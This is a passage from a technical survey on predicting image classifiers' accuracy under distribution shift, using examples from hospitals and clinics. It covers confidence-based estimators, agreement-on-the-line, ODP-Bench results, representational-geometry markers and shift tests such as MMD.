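The simplest estimate is the accuracy on the source validation set, which assumes that nothing has changed. It tends to be much too high. Among the 31,000 networks that Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned, the best of nine architectures misclassified 10.1% of source images and 36.4% of target images on average. The worst misclassified 14.5% and 44.3%. The architectures ranked in almost the same order on source and target images, so source accuracy would still have helped someone choose between them. But it would have badly misled someone who needed an error rate below 15% on target images.

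Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the source and target accuracies of many different networks often fall close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. The line appears after both accuracies go through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

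To use the trend, an engineer measures several existing models on labelled data from both distributions, fits a and b, and then predicts a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, for example, a source accuracy of 90% gives a predicted target accuracy of 76.6%. Because a and b differ between pairs of datasets, fitting them requires labels from the target.

Labels from another shifted dataset are the next best evidence. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on a held-out shifted dataset predicted target accuracy better than source accuracy did. Accuracy on artificially corrupted source images added little once source accuracy was known. A clinic should therefore give more weight to the model's results at two other hospitals than to robustness tests on the vendor's own photographs.

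### Average confidence and difference of confidences

A classifier turns its output scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ), and the largest of these is its confidence in its answer. The average confidence over n unlabelled target inputs is itself an estimate of accuracy:

AC = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ)

This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target, meaning that it is correct on 70% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.7, and likewise for other values. Neural networks tend to be overconfident even on source data. Of the properties that Wenzel and colleagues measured, calibration transferred worst to new distributions, so good calibration on the source is also little help.

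Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for a constant amount of overconfidence by looking only at the change:

DoC = source accuracy − (average confidence on source − average confidence on target)

If confidence falls by seven points, estimated accuracy also falls by seven points. The estimate is exact when the model is overconfident by the same amount on both distributions.

### Average thresholded confidence

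Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence (ATC) is the confidence-threshold method that Mishra and Liu compared with Dis². It works in two steps:

1. On labelled source validation data, choose a threshold t so that the share of confidences below t equals the error rate.
2. On the target, take the share of confidences above t as the predicted accuracy.

If validation accuracy is 80%, the threshold is the value that 20% of the validation confidences fall below. If 35% of the target confidences fall below that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 65%.

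ATC's estimate is accurate as long as the number of inputs below the threshold matches the number the model gets wrong, on the target as well as on the source, even if they are not the same inputs. The estimate depends only on the order of the confidences, so exaggerating all of them in the same way does not change it.

The two-group example from the first section shows how the estimates can differ. Suppose the model is overconfident, with a confidence of 0.99 on group A, where its accuracy is 95%, and about 0.85 on group B, where its accuracy is 70%.

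| Estimate | The mix changes to 30% A, 70% B | 30% of B's labels flip |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 89.2% | 96.2% |
| Difference of confidences | 83% | 90% |
| ATC | 65% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 77.5% | 87.6% |

ATC's accuracy estimate is too low here because its threshold cuts off the least confident 10% of the source data, which is half of group B. That half makes up 35% of the new mix, and ATC counts all of it as errors, although the model is right on most of group B. (In Mishra and Liu's benchmarks, ATC's accuracy estimates were more often too high.) If the confidences had been 0.95 and 0.70, average confidence and DoC would both have given 77.5%, and ATC would still have given 65%. None of the estimates changes from its source value when the labels flip, for the reason already proved.

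### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues (2022) found a way to fit the linear trend without target labels. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, and measuring it requires no labels at all. When the accuracies of a pool of networks fall on a line, the agreements between pairs of those networks tend to fall on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The procedure, agreement-on-the-line, has four steps:

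1. Run every model in the pool on source and target inputs.
2. For each pair of models, compute the agreement on the source and the agreement on the target.
3. Apply the probit function to both and fit a and b.
4. Put each model's source accuracy into the fitted line to get its target accuracy.

The match between the two lines is an empirical regularity and can fail. If every network in the pool identifies gulls by the water behind them, the networks will agree as often on the target as on the source. The fitted line then has a = 1 and b = 0, and the method returns the source accuracy unchanged. The method also needs several networks, so a clinic that bought one classifier would have to train or obtain more for the same task.

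### Adding the spread of predictions

A failing model may confidently predict the same class for nearly every input. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares measures of confidence, measures of dispersity (how evenly the predictions spread over the classes), and measures that combine the two.

The combined measure that did best overall was the nuclear norm. Put the model's probabilities for n target inputs and k classes into a matrix P with n rows and k columns, add up its singular values, and divide by √(min(n, k) · n). The singular values measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its independent directions, so the sum is large only if the rows are both extreme and varied. With ten classes and many inputs:

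- Fully confident predictions spread evenly over the classes score 1.
- Fully confident predictions that all name the same class score 1/√10, or about 0.32.
- Predictions that give every class a probability of 0.1 score 0.1.

Average confidence would be 100% in both of the first two cases. The nuclear norm is a score, though, and has to be converted into an accuracy. Deng and colleagues fitted a line between score and accuracy on corrupted copies of labelled images. Real shifted datasets such as ImageNet-V2, a test set collected later to replicate ImageNet's, fell close to that line.

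They ran two kinds of test. In the first, they followed one model across many datasets and measured how well a straight line related each score to accuracy. Over all their setups, the average R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC and 0.87 for DoC. The confidence measures did badly on some networks. With ConvNeXt, a modern image network, R² on corrupted ImageNet images was 0.41 for ATC and 0.97 for the nuclear norm.

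The second test ranked many models on one dataset at a time. ATC and the nuclear norm both had an average rank correlation of 0.94 on the ImageNet variants. On small images with heavy noise, ATC fell to 0.22 while the nuclear norm stayed at 0.94. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, ATC had a correlation of 0.11 and the nuclear norm 0.77.

The nuclear norm's weakness is that it gives higher scores when predictions are spread evenly across classes. If pneumonia has become rare, a good classifier should seldom predict it, and its nuclear norm score will drop. When Deng and colleagues made the classes unequal, the combined measures became unreliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable throughout.

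### The same ten methods on 29 datasets

Papers that propose an estimate usually test it on a few datasets, often artificially corrupted images. The benchmark *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies.

COTT is a thresholded version of a method that measures how far a model's predicted probabilities on the target would have to move to match the class frequencies of the source. The dispersion score is the only one of the ten methods that uses internals. It groups target inputs by the model's predicted class and measures how far apart the groups lie in the representation. The table shows part of the results, but its averages cover all 29 datasets.

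| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Nuclear norm | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-V2 (re-collected images) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| DomainNet (new artistic styles) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| TerraInc (new camera locations) | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
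| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| CelebA (hardest subgroup of faces) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| CheXpert (hardest subgroup of chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Average of 29 datasets | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Yu and colleagues counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, but only four were effective on corrupted ImageNet images. Agreement-on-the-line did best on several of the datasets with new styles or newly collected images, and ATC did best on satellite images from later years. None of the ten was effective on TerraInc or iWildCam, which both contain photographs of animals from cameras in new places.

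Nine methods are effective on NICO++, an encouraging exception among the natural shifts. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because its backgrounds change a lot while the relation between image and label changes little. That fits the theory, but one dataset is weak evidence for it.

On the hardest subgroups, many methods ranked the models backwards. Yu and colleagues attribute this to confident errors. For example, blond hair is correlated with being a woman in CelebA's training photographs, so networks confidently label blond men as not blond. To check whether the small range of labels in a subgroup was the cause instead, they tested five of the methods on one class at a time in a dataset without such a strong shortcut. Average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79.

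COTT probably has a second problem on CelebA, because labelling blond men correctly makes a model's score worse. A classifier that gets every blond man right answers "blond" every time, which is very different from the mix of hair colours in the source.

The internals-based dispersion score, in the last column of the table, had the highest correlation of all ten methods on both CelebA and CheXpert, where ATC was weak. But its average correlation was much lower than ATC's, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the people they mention, its correlation was −0.85. The evidence for using internals therefore comes more from the hard subgroups than from the average.

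### Testing under covariate shift and label shift separately

The ODP-Bench datasets mix several kinds of shift. Moreo tested ATC, DoC and LEAP (a method built for label shift) under each kind separately and measured the gap between predicted and true accuracy. For covariate shift, Moreo trained language models to recognise favourable reviews from one website and tested them on samples with a growing share of reviews from another. For label shift, Moreo trained four kinds of simpler classifier on ten tabular datasets and varied the share of positive examples in the test samples from 0 to 100%. Under covariate shift, ATC, DoC and LEAP, which were all built to predict accuracy, tended to do better than methods adapted from related tasks.

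One of those tasks is estimating class frequencies, and Moreo proves that for yes-or-no classifiers it is equivalent to predicting accuracy, in the sense that a perfect method for either gives a perfect method for the other. One direction takes a line:

share of positives = (accuracy on "yes" answers × share of "yes" answers) + (error rate on "no" answers × share of "no" answers)

This gives a clinic a way to check an accuracy estimate without labelling any images. In the X-ray example, where 78% of images at the new hospital showed a shadow, the covariate-shift assumption implies that 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 61% of patients have pneumonia, while the label-shift assumption implies 80%. If the hospital estimates from its records that about 60% of such patients have pneumonia, the label-shift estimate of 86% accuracy looks wrong.

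When Moreo used the same families of methods to estimate class frequencies, the best ones under covariate shift were generally among the worst under label shift, and vice versa. DoC was an exception and did fairly well under both. However, Moreo's version of DoC learns its correction from resampled validation sets, and in the label-shift experiments those sets had varied class frequencies, so the correction was fitted to the kind of shift being tested. There was no way to create similar sets for covariate shift from source data alone, so Moreo used ordinary random samples in those experiments.

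### Models off the line and lines that slope down

Some models are well above the linear trend, so a line fitted to ordinary networks underestimates their target accuracy. *Models Out Of Line* (2022), by Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, studies several kinds, including pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed, and networks based on CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images.

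The trend also depended on the kind of corruption. Among pruned networks, source accuracy often predicted accuracy on re-collected images well, but it did not do so for pixelated and noisy images. Some pruning methods search a network's random initial weights for a good subnetwork. Among the subnetworks found this way, higher source accuracy could go with lower accuracy on noisy images.

A shortcut can produce the same reversal, as the gulls and thrushes show. A network that looks only at the background is 95% accurate on the source and 60% on the target. Suppose that a network that looks only at the bird is 85% accurate on both, because some of the photographs are blurred. Now take a range of networks that use the background for a random share r of the photographs and the bird for the rest:

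source accuracy = 85 + 10r

target accuracy = 85 − 25r

Target accuracy falls by 2.5 points for each extra point of source accuracy, so choosing the network with the best validation score selects the one with the worst target accuracy. Confidence doesn't help, because the same share of photographs shows water in both sets. If the background-only network's confidence depends only on the background, its average confidence is the same on both sets, and DoC and ATC both estimate its target accuracy at 95%.

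In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect if the inputs also contain nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. A model has to use these features to fit the wrong labels. This may reduce accuracy only a little on the source but a lot on a target where the features take new values. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the target error of a linear classifier, under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features, and found negative correlations between source and target accuracy in experiments on synthetic and real data.

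Wenzel and colleagues never saw a downward slope, but their networks all started from ImageNet training and then learned from standard benchmark data. These reversals came from noisy labels, strong shortcuts or unusual pruning, so they don't contradict that result. Downward slopes are probably uncommon in curated image benchmarks. With hospital records, where labels are often wrong and shortcuts such as surgical ink are common, a good validation score is weaker evidence.

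### Rules for a fair comparison

Published figures for the same method can differ widely. On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.94 in Deng and colleagues' tests and 0.26 in ODP-Bench. Deng and colleagues used 180 models from a public library and 90 models that link images to text, while ODP-Bench used 109 models from another library. Competing methods therefore have to rank the same pool of models, and the pool should contain different architectures. Yu and colleagues point out that several earlier papers reported correlations above 0.95 computed within a single architecture, which is an easier task.

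The formulas also need checking. ODP-Bench defines DoC as the change in confidence alone, while Deng and colleagues add that change to the source accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the first version scored 0.34 and the second 0.95. The pools also differed, but leaving out source accuracy, the best single predictor, probably contributed to the gap.

Source accuracy also belongs in the comparison because ATC equals it by construction on unshifted data. Wherever the linear trend is strong, ATC will therefore rank models well even if it detects nothing about the shift. ODP-Bench doesn't include source accuracy among its ten methods, so ATC's 0.99 on ImageNet-V2 is hard to interpret. Wenzel and colleagues regressed target accuracy on source accuracy, then measured whether each other score correlated with the residuals. After this adjustment, most measures computed on source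 data added little. Scores based on representations or circuits should be tested the same way.

Every method should also have the same data. Average confidence needs only target inputs, while DoC and ATC need labelled source data as well. Agreement-on-the-line requires additional models, and the nuclear norm needs datasets of known accuracy before it can give a percentage. If developers used target labels to choose an internal score's layer or settings, the score has an advantage over all of these methods and should be compared with an estimate made directly from those labels. Using target labels to choose the sign of a score can give it the same kind of advantage. One method in ODP-Bench, based on the energy of the model's outputs, had a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.54 on CheXpert, so nobody could have known in advance whether a higher score meant better or worse performance.

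Results should include the average error in percentage points alongside the rank correlation. Estimates of 90%, 85% and 80% for models whose true accuracies are 70%, 65% and 60% have a perfect rank correlation but are all 20 points too high. R² can also mislead, because it ignores whether the fitted line slopes up or down. Yu and colleagues give a case in which R² was 0.88 although the score ranked the models almost exactly backwards. A clinic with one model has nothing to rank, so it needs to know the typical error in points for a single model across many shifts.

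Results on one dataset are not enough to judge a method. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares training methods meant to stop models relying on shortcuts, and finds that results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds, correlate negatively with results on NICO++. Accuracy estimators also perform inconsistently across these two datasets. COTT's rank correlation is 0.97 on NICO++ and −0.88 on Waterbirds.

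## Comparing models by the geometry of their representations

Most of the estimates above need inputs from the target, and sometimes there are none yet. A hospital building a skin disease classifier on a pretrained image network may have to choose the network before collecting any photographs. It can compare the candidates' accuracy on the source data or examine how each network arranges that data in its representation.

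Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They compare their markers to medical biomarkers. Doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease well before anyone had mapped the pathways behind it, and a number computed from a network's representation might likewise predict failure without an explanation of the network's circuits. In their main experiments, the target contains classes that the network never learned, so the markers predict how useful the network's features are for a new task, not whether its existing answers stay correct.

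### The cloud of points that each class forms

ResNet-50 represents each photograph as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, so 50 photographs of dogs form a cloud of 50 points, and 50 photographs of cats form a second cloud. Because the output layer is linear, it can tell all the cats from all the dogs only if a flat surface separates the two clouds.

In 2,048 dimensions this is too easy a test, since a flat surface can separate almost any 100 points however they are labelled. Chou and colleagues use a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which makes the test harder by projecting the clouds onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds stay separable at least half the time. A low N_crit means that the network has pulled the classes well apart. GLUE splits it into parts:

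N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + R_eff⁻²))

- P is the number of classes compared, which is 2 for a pair.
- D_eff, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of independent directions in which members of a class differ from one another.
- R_eff, the effective radius, is roughly the size of those differences divided by the length of the class's average vector.
- Ψ_eff, the effective utility, is the share of N_crit that comes from variation within the classes. It lies between 0 and 1.

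For example, with P = 2, D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.9, N_crit is 20 / (0.9 × 2) = 11.1. Halving only the radius raises 1 + R_eff⁻² from 2 to 5 and lowers N_crit to 4.4. If the dimension halves instead, N_crit falls to 5.6.

Utility, Ψ_eff, is the fraction of N_crit due to variation within classes. That variation accounts for P · D_eff / (1 + R_eff⁻²) dimensions, which is 10 of the 11.1 in the example. The formula therefore holds by definition. If a network compresses each class to a single point, variation within classes contributes nothing, but N_crit is still at least 1, so Ψ_eff is 0. Low utility is a sign that the network kept compressing its classes after this stopped making them much easier to separate.

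GLUE computes all three measures from "anchor points", the points in and between the examples that most constrain a separating surface. It finds these points for each of many random directions. They play the same role as the support vectors of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it.

### Participation ratio, numerical rank and neural collapse

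Simpler measures of compression exist. The participation ratio starts from the variances λᵢ of a class along its principal directions and computes

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This is the effective sample size formula again, with variances in place of weights. If a class varies equally in four directions, PR is 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, PR is 1.06, because one direction has nearly all the variance.

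Numerical rank counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, so it is 4 in both cases. Neither measure depends on where the other classes lie, so a direction that leads from cats towards dogs counts the same as one that leads away from every other class.

Neural collapse is a pattern that Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020. As *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises it, variation within each class vanishes, the class averages move to equal distances from one another, and the weights of the output layer line up with those averages. A score called NC1 measures how far the first of these changes has gone:

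NC1 = (1/P) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. NC1 is the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, so a smaller value means a more collapsed representation.

### Correlations among networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They used five architectures and two training algorithms, SGD and AdamW. For each combination they tried four learning rates, four values of weight decay (which penalises large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks they analysed had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

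They then trained a linear probe on each network's representations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which occur in CIFAR-10. The probe's test accuracy was the quantity to predict. Further experiments added other sizes of two architectures and a second target dataset, a subset of ImageNet. In each of the resulting 16 settings, they computed the Pearson correlation between every marker and the probe accuracy. The table summarises the values from Chou and colleagues' conference poster.

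| Measure on source test data | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Source accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

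Networks with more compressed classes did worse on new classes in every setting. The participation ratio predicted this almost as well as effective dimension in 14 of the 16 settings, but its correlation fell to 0.24 and 0.20 in the other two. The correlations for dimension and utility never differed by more than 0.08, so utility may not add much. Measuring the markers on training images gave similar results, so the method doesn't require a held-out set.

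Source accuracy did badly because the sign of its correlation changed between groups of networks, while the sign for effective dimension stayed the same. For VGG-19, an older image network, trained with SGD, source accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, which has the wrong sign but is slightly stronger than the 0.94 for effective dimension. Among those networks, effective dimension can have added little to what source accuracy already predicted. For ResNet-18 trained with AdamW, the correlation for source accuracy was 0.76.

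### Two sets of ImageNet weights

A sign found on small networks should also be tested on different ones, so Chou and colleagues took 20 of the many architectures for which PyTorch, a machine learning library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights. They called the sets v1 and v2, where v2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They measured dimension and utility on ImageNet photographs, using 100 random pairs of classes with 50 photographs per class, and trained linear probes on nine other datasets.

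Their rule predicts that one version will transfer better if both its dimension and its utility are higher, each by more than the sum of the two versions' standard errors. Otherwise it makes no prediction. The table shows one case where the rule succeeded and one where it failed, with accuracies in percent.

| | MobileNetV3 v1 | MobileNetV3 v2 | ViT-H/14 v1 | ViT-H/14 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 13.07 | 10.06 | 9.89 | 8.32 |
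| Effective utility | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet (source) | 74.04 | 75.27 | 85.71 | 88.55 |
| Pets | 89.16 | 91.05 | 96.33 | 96.73 |
| Flowers | 89.71 | 85.82 | 99.64 | 99.64 |
| Food | 72.79 | 71.94 | 95.95 | 95.60 |
| Wild species | 36.56 | 37.66 | 59.60 | 69.76 |
| Places | 44.39 | 43.70 | 52.02 | 53.29 |
| Cars | 53.28 | 49.97 | 85.48 | 88.88 |
| Textures | 67.64 | 66.28 | 77.66 | 79.73 |
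| Aircraft | 41.60 | 34.86 | 46.91 | 55.17 |
| Skin lesions | 80.29 | 80.12 | 83.98 | 84.75 |

For MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, the rule predicts that v1 will do better. This is correct on seven of the nine datasets, even though v1 is 1.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. V1's advantage is 6.7 points on aircraft but only 0.2 on skin lesions, so the hospital in the example would hardly notice the difference.

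For ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, the rule also predicts that v1 will do better, but this is true only on food. v2 is better by 10 points on wild species and 8 on aircraft. The two versions of the vision transformers differ in an unusual way, which is how much of the network was trained on ImageNet. In v1, developers trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, while in v2 they trained the whole network. In ViT-H/14, this extra training compressed the ImageNet classes but still improved the features for most other tasks. Across the three vision transformers, the rule was right in 12 of 27 comparisons, compared with 80 of 99 for the other networks.

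In total, the rule was right 92 times out of 126, or 73%. Chou and colleagues say this covers 15 architectures, but their table lists 14, which matches the total of 126 (14 times 9). The poster includes a fifteenth, a ResNeXt network on which the rule was right five times out of nine. Adding it gives 97 out of 135, or 72%.

The paper compares the 73% with 37% for source accuracy. The 37% corresponds to 67 of 180 comparisons, so it appears to cover all 20 architectures, including those for which the rule made no prediction. On the same 126 comparisons used for the 73%, source accuracy is right 40 times, or 32%, so the markers' advantage is larger than the paper's figures suggest.

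But v2 always has the higher source accuracy here, by construction. Always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers pointed to v1 in 13 of the 14 pairs, so they beat that simple rule only because of WideResNet-50, where they pointed to v2 and were right in eight of nine comparisons. Still, nobody could have known beforehand that v1 was usually the better choice, and the markers did indicate it. But the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because each pair of weights is used in nine comparisons and eight of the 14 pairs are RegNets.

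The test also gives little reason to prefer GLUE to simpler measures. Chou and colleagues repeated the procedure with NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and within-class distance, alone and in pairs. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, and some of these alternatives did slightly better than GLUE's dimension and utility together.

### Why compression might hurt on new classes

Chou and colleagues attribute the pattern to overspecialisation. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can ignore stripes. If it does, it represents striped and plain cats the same way, and a probe trained later on the frozen representation can't use stripes to tell tigers from lions. Low effective dimension would then mean that the network relies on few features, which resembles reliance on a shortcut. They leave a rigorous link between the two for future work, and none of their measures identifies which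 feature a network relies on.

An earlier experiment supports this account more directly. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different loss functions, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average cosine distance overall. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest separation (0.35) and the lowest ImageNet accuracy (77.0%), but its features were the best for most other tasks. Cosine softmax, a variant, gave a separation of 0.64 and an ImageNet accuracy of 77.9%, but linear probes on its features identified car models with 36.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for softmax cross-entropy. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between separation and average probe accuracy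 was −0.93.

Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.04 to 0.08, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, increased separation from 0.56 to 0.77. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated training recipes, although the temperature may affect more than separation.

It may also explain part of the result on PyTorch's weights. The improved recipes behind the v2 weights can include label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly softened labels. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered accuracy on cars by 5.5 points.

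Compression also increases from layer to layer within a network. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) finds that numerical rank drops over the later layers of trained networks, along with the accuracy of linear probes on new classes. In most of the experiments, the best layer for a probe was the last one before this drop. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) suggests that the effect may be stronger in networks trained on small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

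A pattern found by comparing layers may not hold when comparing models. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports NC1 and average transfer error over eight datasets for two networks, one with an output classifier fixed in advance and the other with a trained one.

| Network and layer | NC1 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, later layer | 0.088 | 84.4% |
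| Fixed classifier, earlier layer | 3.794 | 57.4% |
| Trained classifier, later layer | 0.393 | 66.4% |
| Trained classifier, earlier layer | 2.175 | 41.9% |

Within each network, the more collapsed layer transfers worse. But between the two networks' earlier layers, the more collapsed one transfers better, so using NC1 at that layer to pick the less collapsed network would have led to the wrong choice.

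### Corrupted images and familiar classes

If the harm comes from specialising in the source classes, compression should do little damage when the classes stay the same. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by discarding the networks' ImageNet output layer and relearning the original 1,000 classes from 40,000 images. In this test, the networks with the highest class separation did best. Their features had overfitted to the classes rather than to the individual training images.

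The results on the pet photographs support the same conclusion. Kornblith and colleagues found that 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. On this dataset, Chou and colleagues' markers were right for only 4 of the 14 pairs of weights, while source accuracy was right for 11.

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on copies of the images altered by corruptions such as noise, fog and pixelation. The corruptions didn't change the labels, so the researchers could score the networks' own answers without training a probe. Here source accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every corruption, and the earlier relation between compression and failure did not hold.

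High effective dimension is therefore not evidence that a finished classifier will keep working after an ordinary covariate shift, such as a new camera. The markers also give no evidence about whether predictions survive concept shift, because the probe learns the new relation between inputs and labels from target labels. An earlier version of the work, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, states in its abstract that the image classes differ between training and evaluation. The later version's abstract reports the main finding without this condition.

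### When low dimension accompanies good results

Higher accuracy can go with either lower or higher dimension, depending on the comparison. According to *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with a lower-dimensional last layer had higher test accuracy on the source. Ma and colleagues followed single networks through training and saw dimension fall as accuracy rose. With wrong labels in the training data, dimension first fell and then rose again as the network overfitted. However, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that across 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, higher output dimension went with higher accuracy (partial correlation of 0.75, adjusted for model capacity).

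Neural collapse can also help with new classes. In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argue that when a network learns many classes, its representations of images from unseen classes also form tight clusters, so a few labelled examples are enough to locate each one. A follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), finds that with more source classes, collapse on new classes becomes stronger and accuracy from a few examples improves.

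This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on overspecialisation. With five labelled photographs per class, a probe can't learn much beyond where each class is centred, so tight clusters are an advantage. With hundreds per class, it can use finer differences if the network has kept them. The number of source classes probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation because Kornblith and colleagues found the harm from class separation in networks trained on 1,000 classes. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) studies the question mathematically and identifies conditions where low-dimensional representations help on later tasks and others where high-dimensional ones do.

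Outside ordinary image classifiers, the evidence is weaker still. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), effective rank, another count of the directions a representation uses, did not put four brain-scan networks in the order of their accuracy at detecting disease. In *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026), a method for training on unlabelled images raised effective rank, but transfer performance tracked source accuracy instead. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined 108 small language models and found that the effective rank of the matrix that produces their outputs was related to performance but did not determine it.

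Among image classifiers, the comparison makes sense only between networks with similar accuracy on the source task. Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to such networks because an untrained network has a very high effective dimension but useless features. The comparison is also useful only if the hospital plans to keep the network frozen. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers and cars, v1 sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions ended at similar accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues also found similar accuracy after full retraining, with averages over eight datasets between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses.

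## Measuring how far hidden activations move on unlabelled target data

Once the hospital has photographs from its new camera, it can run them through the network and compare their representations with those of the source validation images, without needing any diagnoses. This works well for detecting that the inputs have changed, but it is much less reliable for estimating how much the change has reduced accuracy, because many changes to the inputs don't affect a network's predictions.

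The standard way to detect shift is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Most such tests work poorly on raw photographs, which have too many dimensions. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of detecting shift and got the best results by reducing the dimensionality of the inputs with a pretrained classifier, then running a two-sample test.

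### Two distances between clouds of activations

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a measure of similarity between two vectors, called a kernel. A common choice is

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / (2b²))

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width b sets how fast it falls, and engineers often use the median distance between pairs of vectors. If nothing has shifted, a source vector is on average as similar to a target vector as it is to another source vector. MMD measures the departure from this:

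MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

Here s and s′ are independent source representations, and t and t′ are independent target ones. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test has three steps:

1. Compute the representations of equal numbers of source and target inputs. The source inputs should be held out from training, because a network often represents its training images differently from new ones even without a shift.
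2. Replace each expectation with an average over pairs, leaving out pairs of a vector with itself.
3. Pool all the vectors, split them at random into two new sets, and recompute MMD². Repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, report a shift.

The test shows whether there is a shift, not whether it matters. With enough photographs, even a trivial difference in brightness becomes statistically significant. (A hospital that repeats the test every week also needs a stricter threshold.)

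The Fréchet distance simplifies each cloud to a Gaussian with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

FD² = ‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + trace(Σₛ + Σₜ − 2(ΣₛΣₜ)^½)

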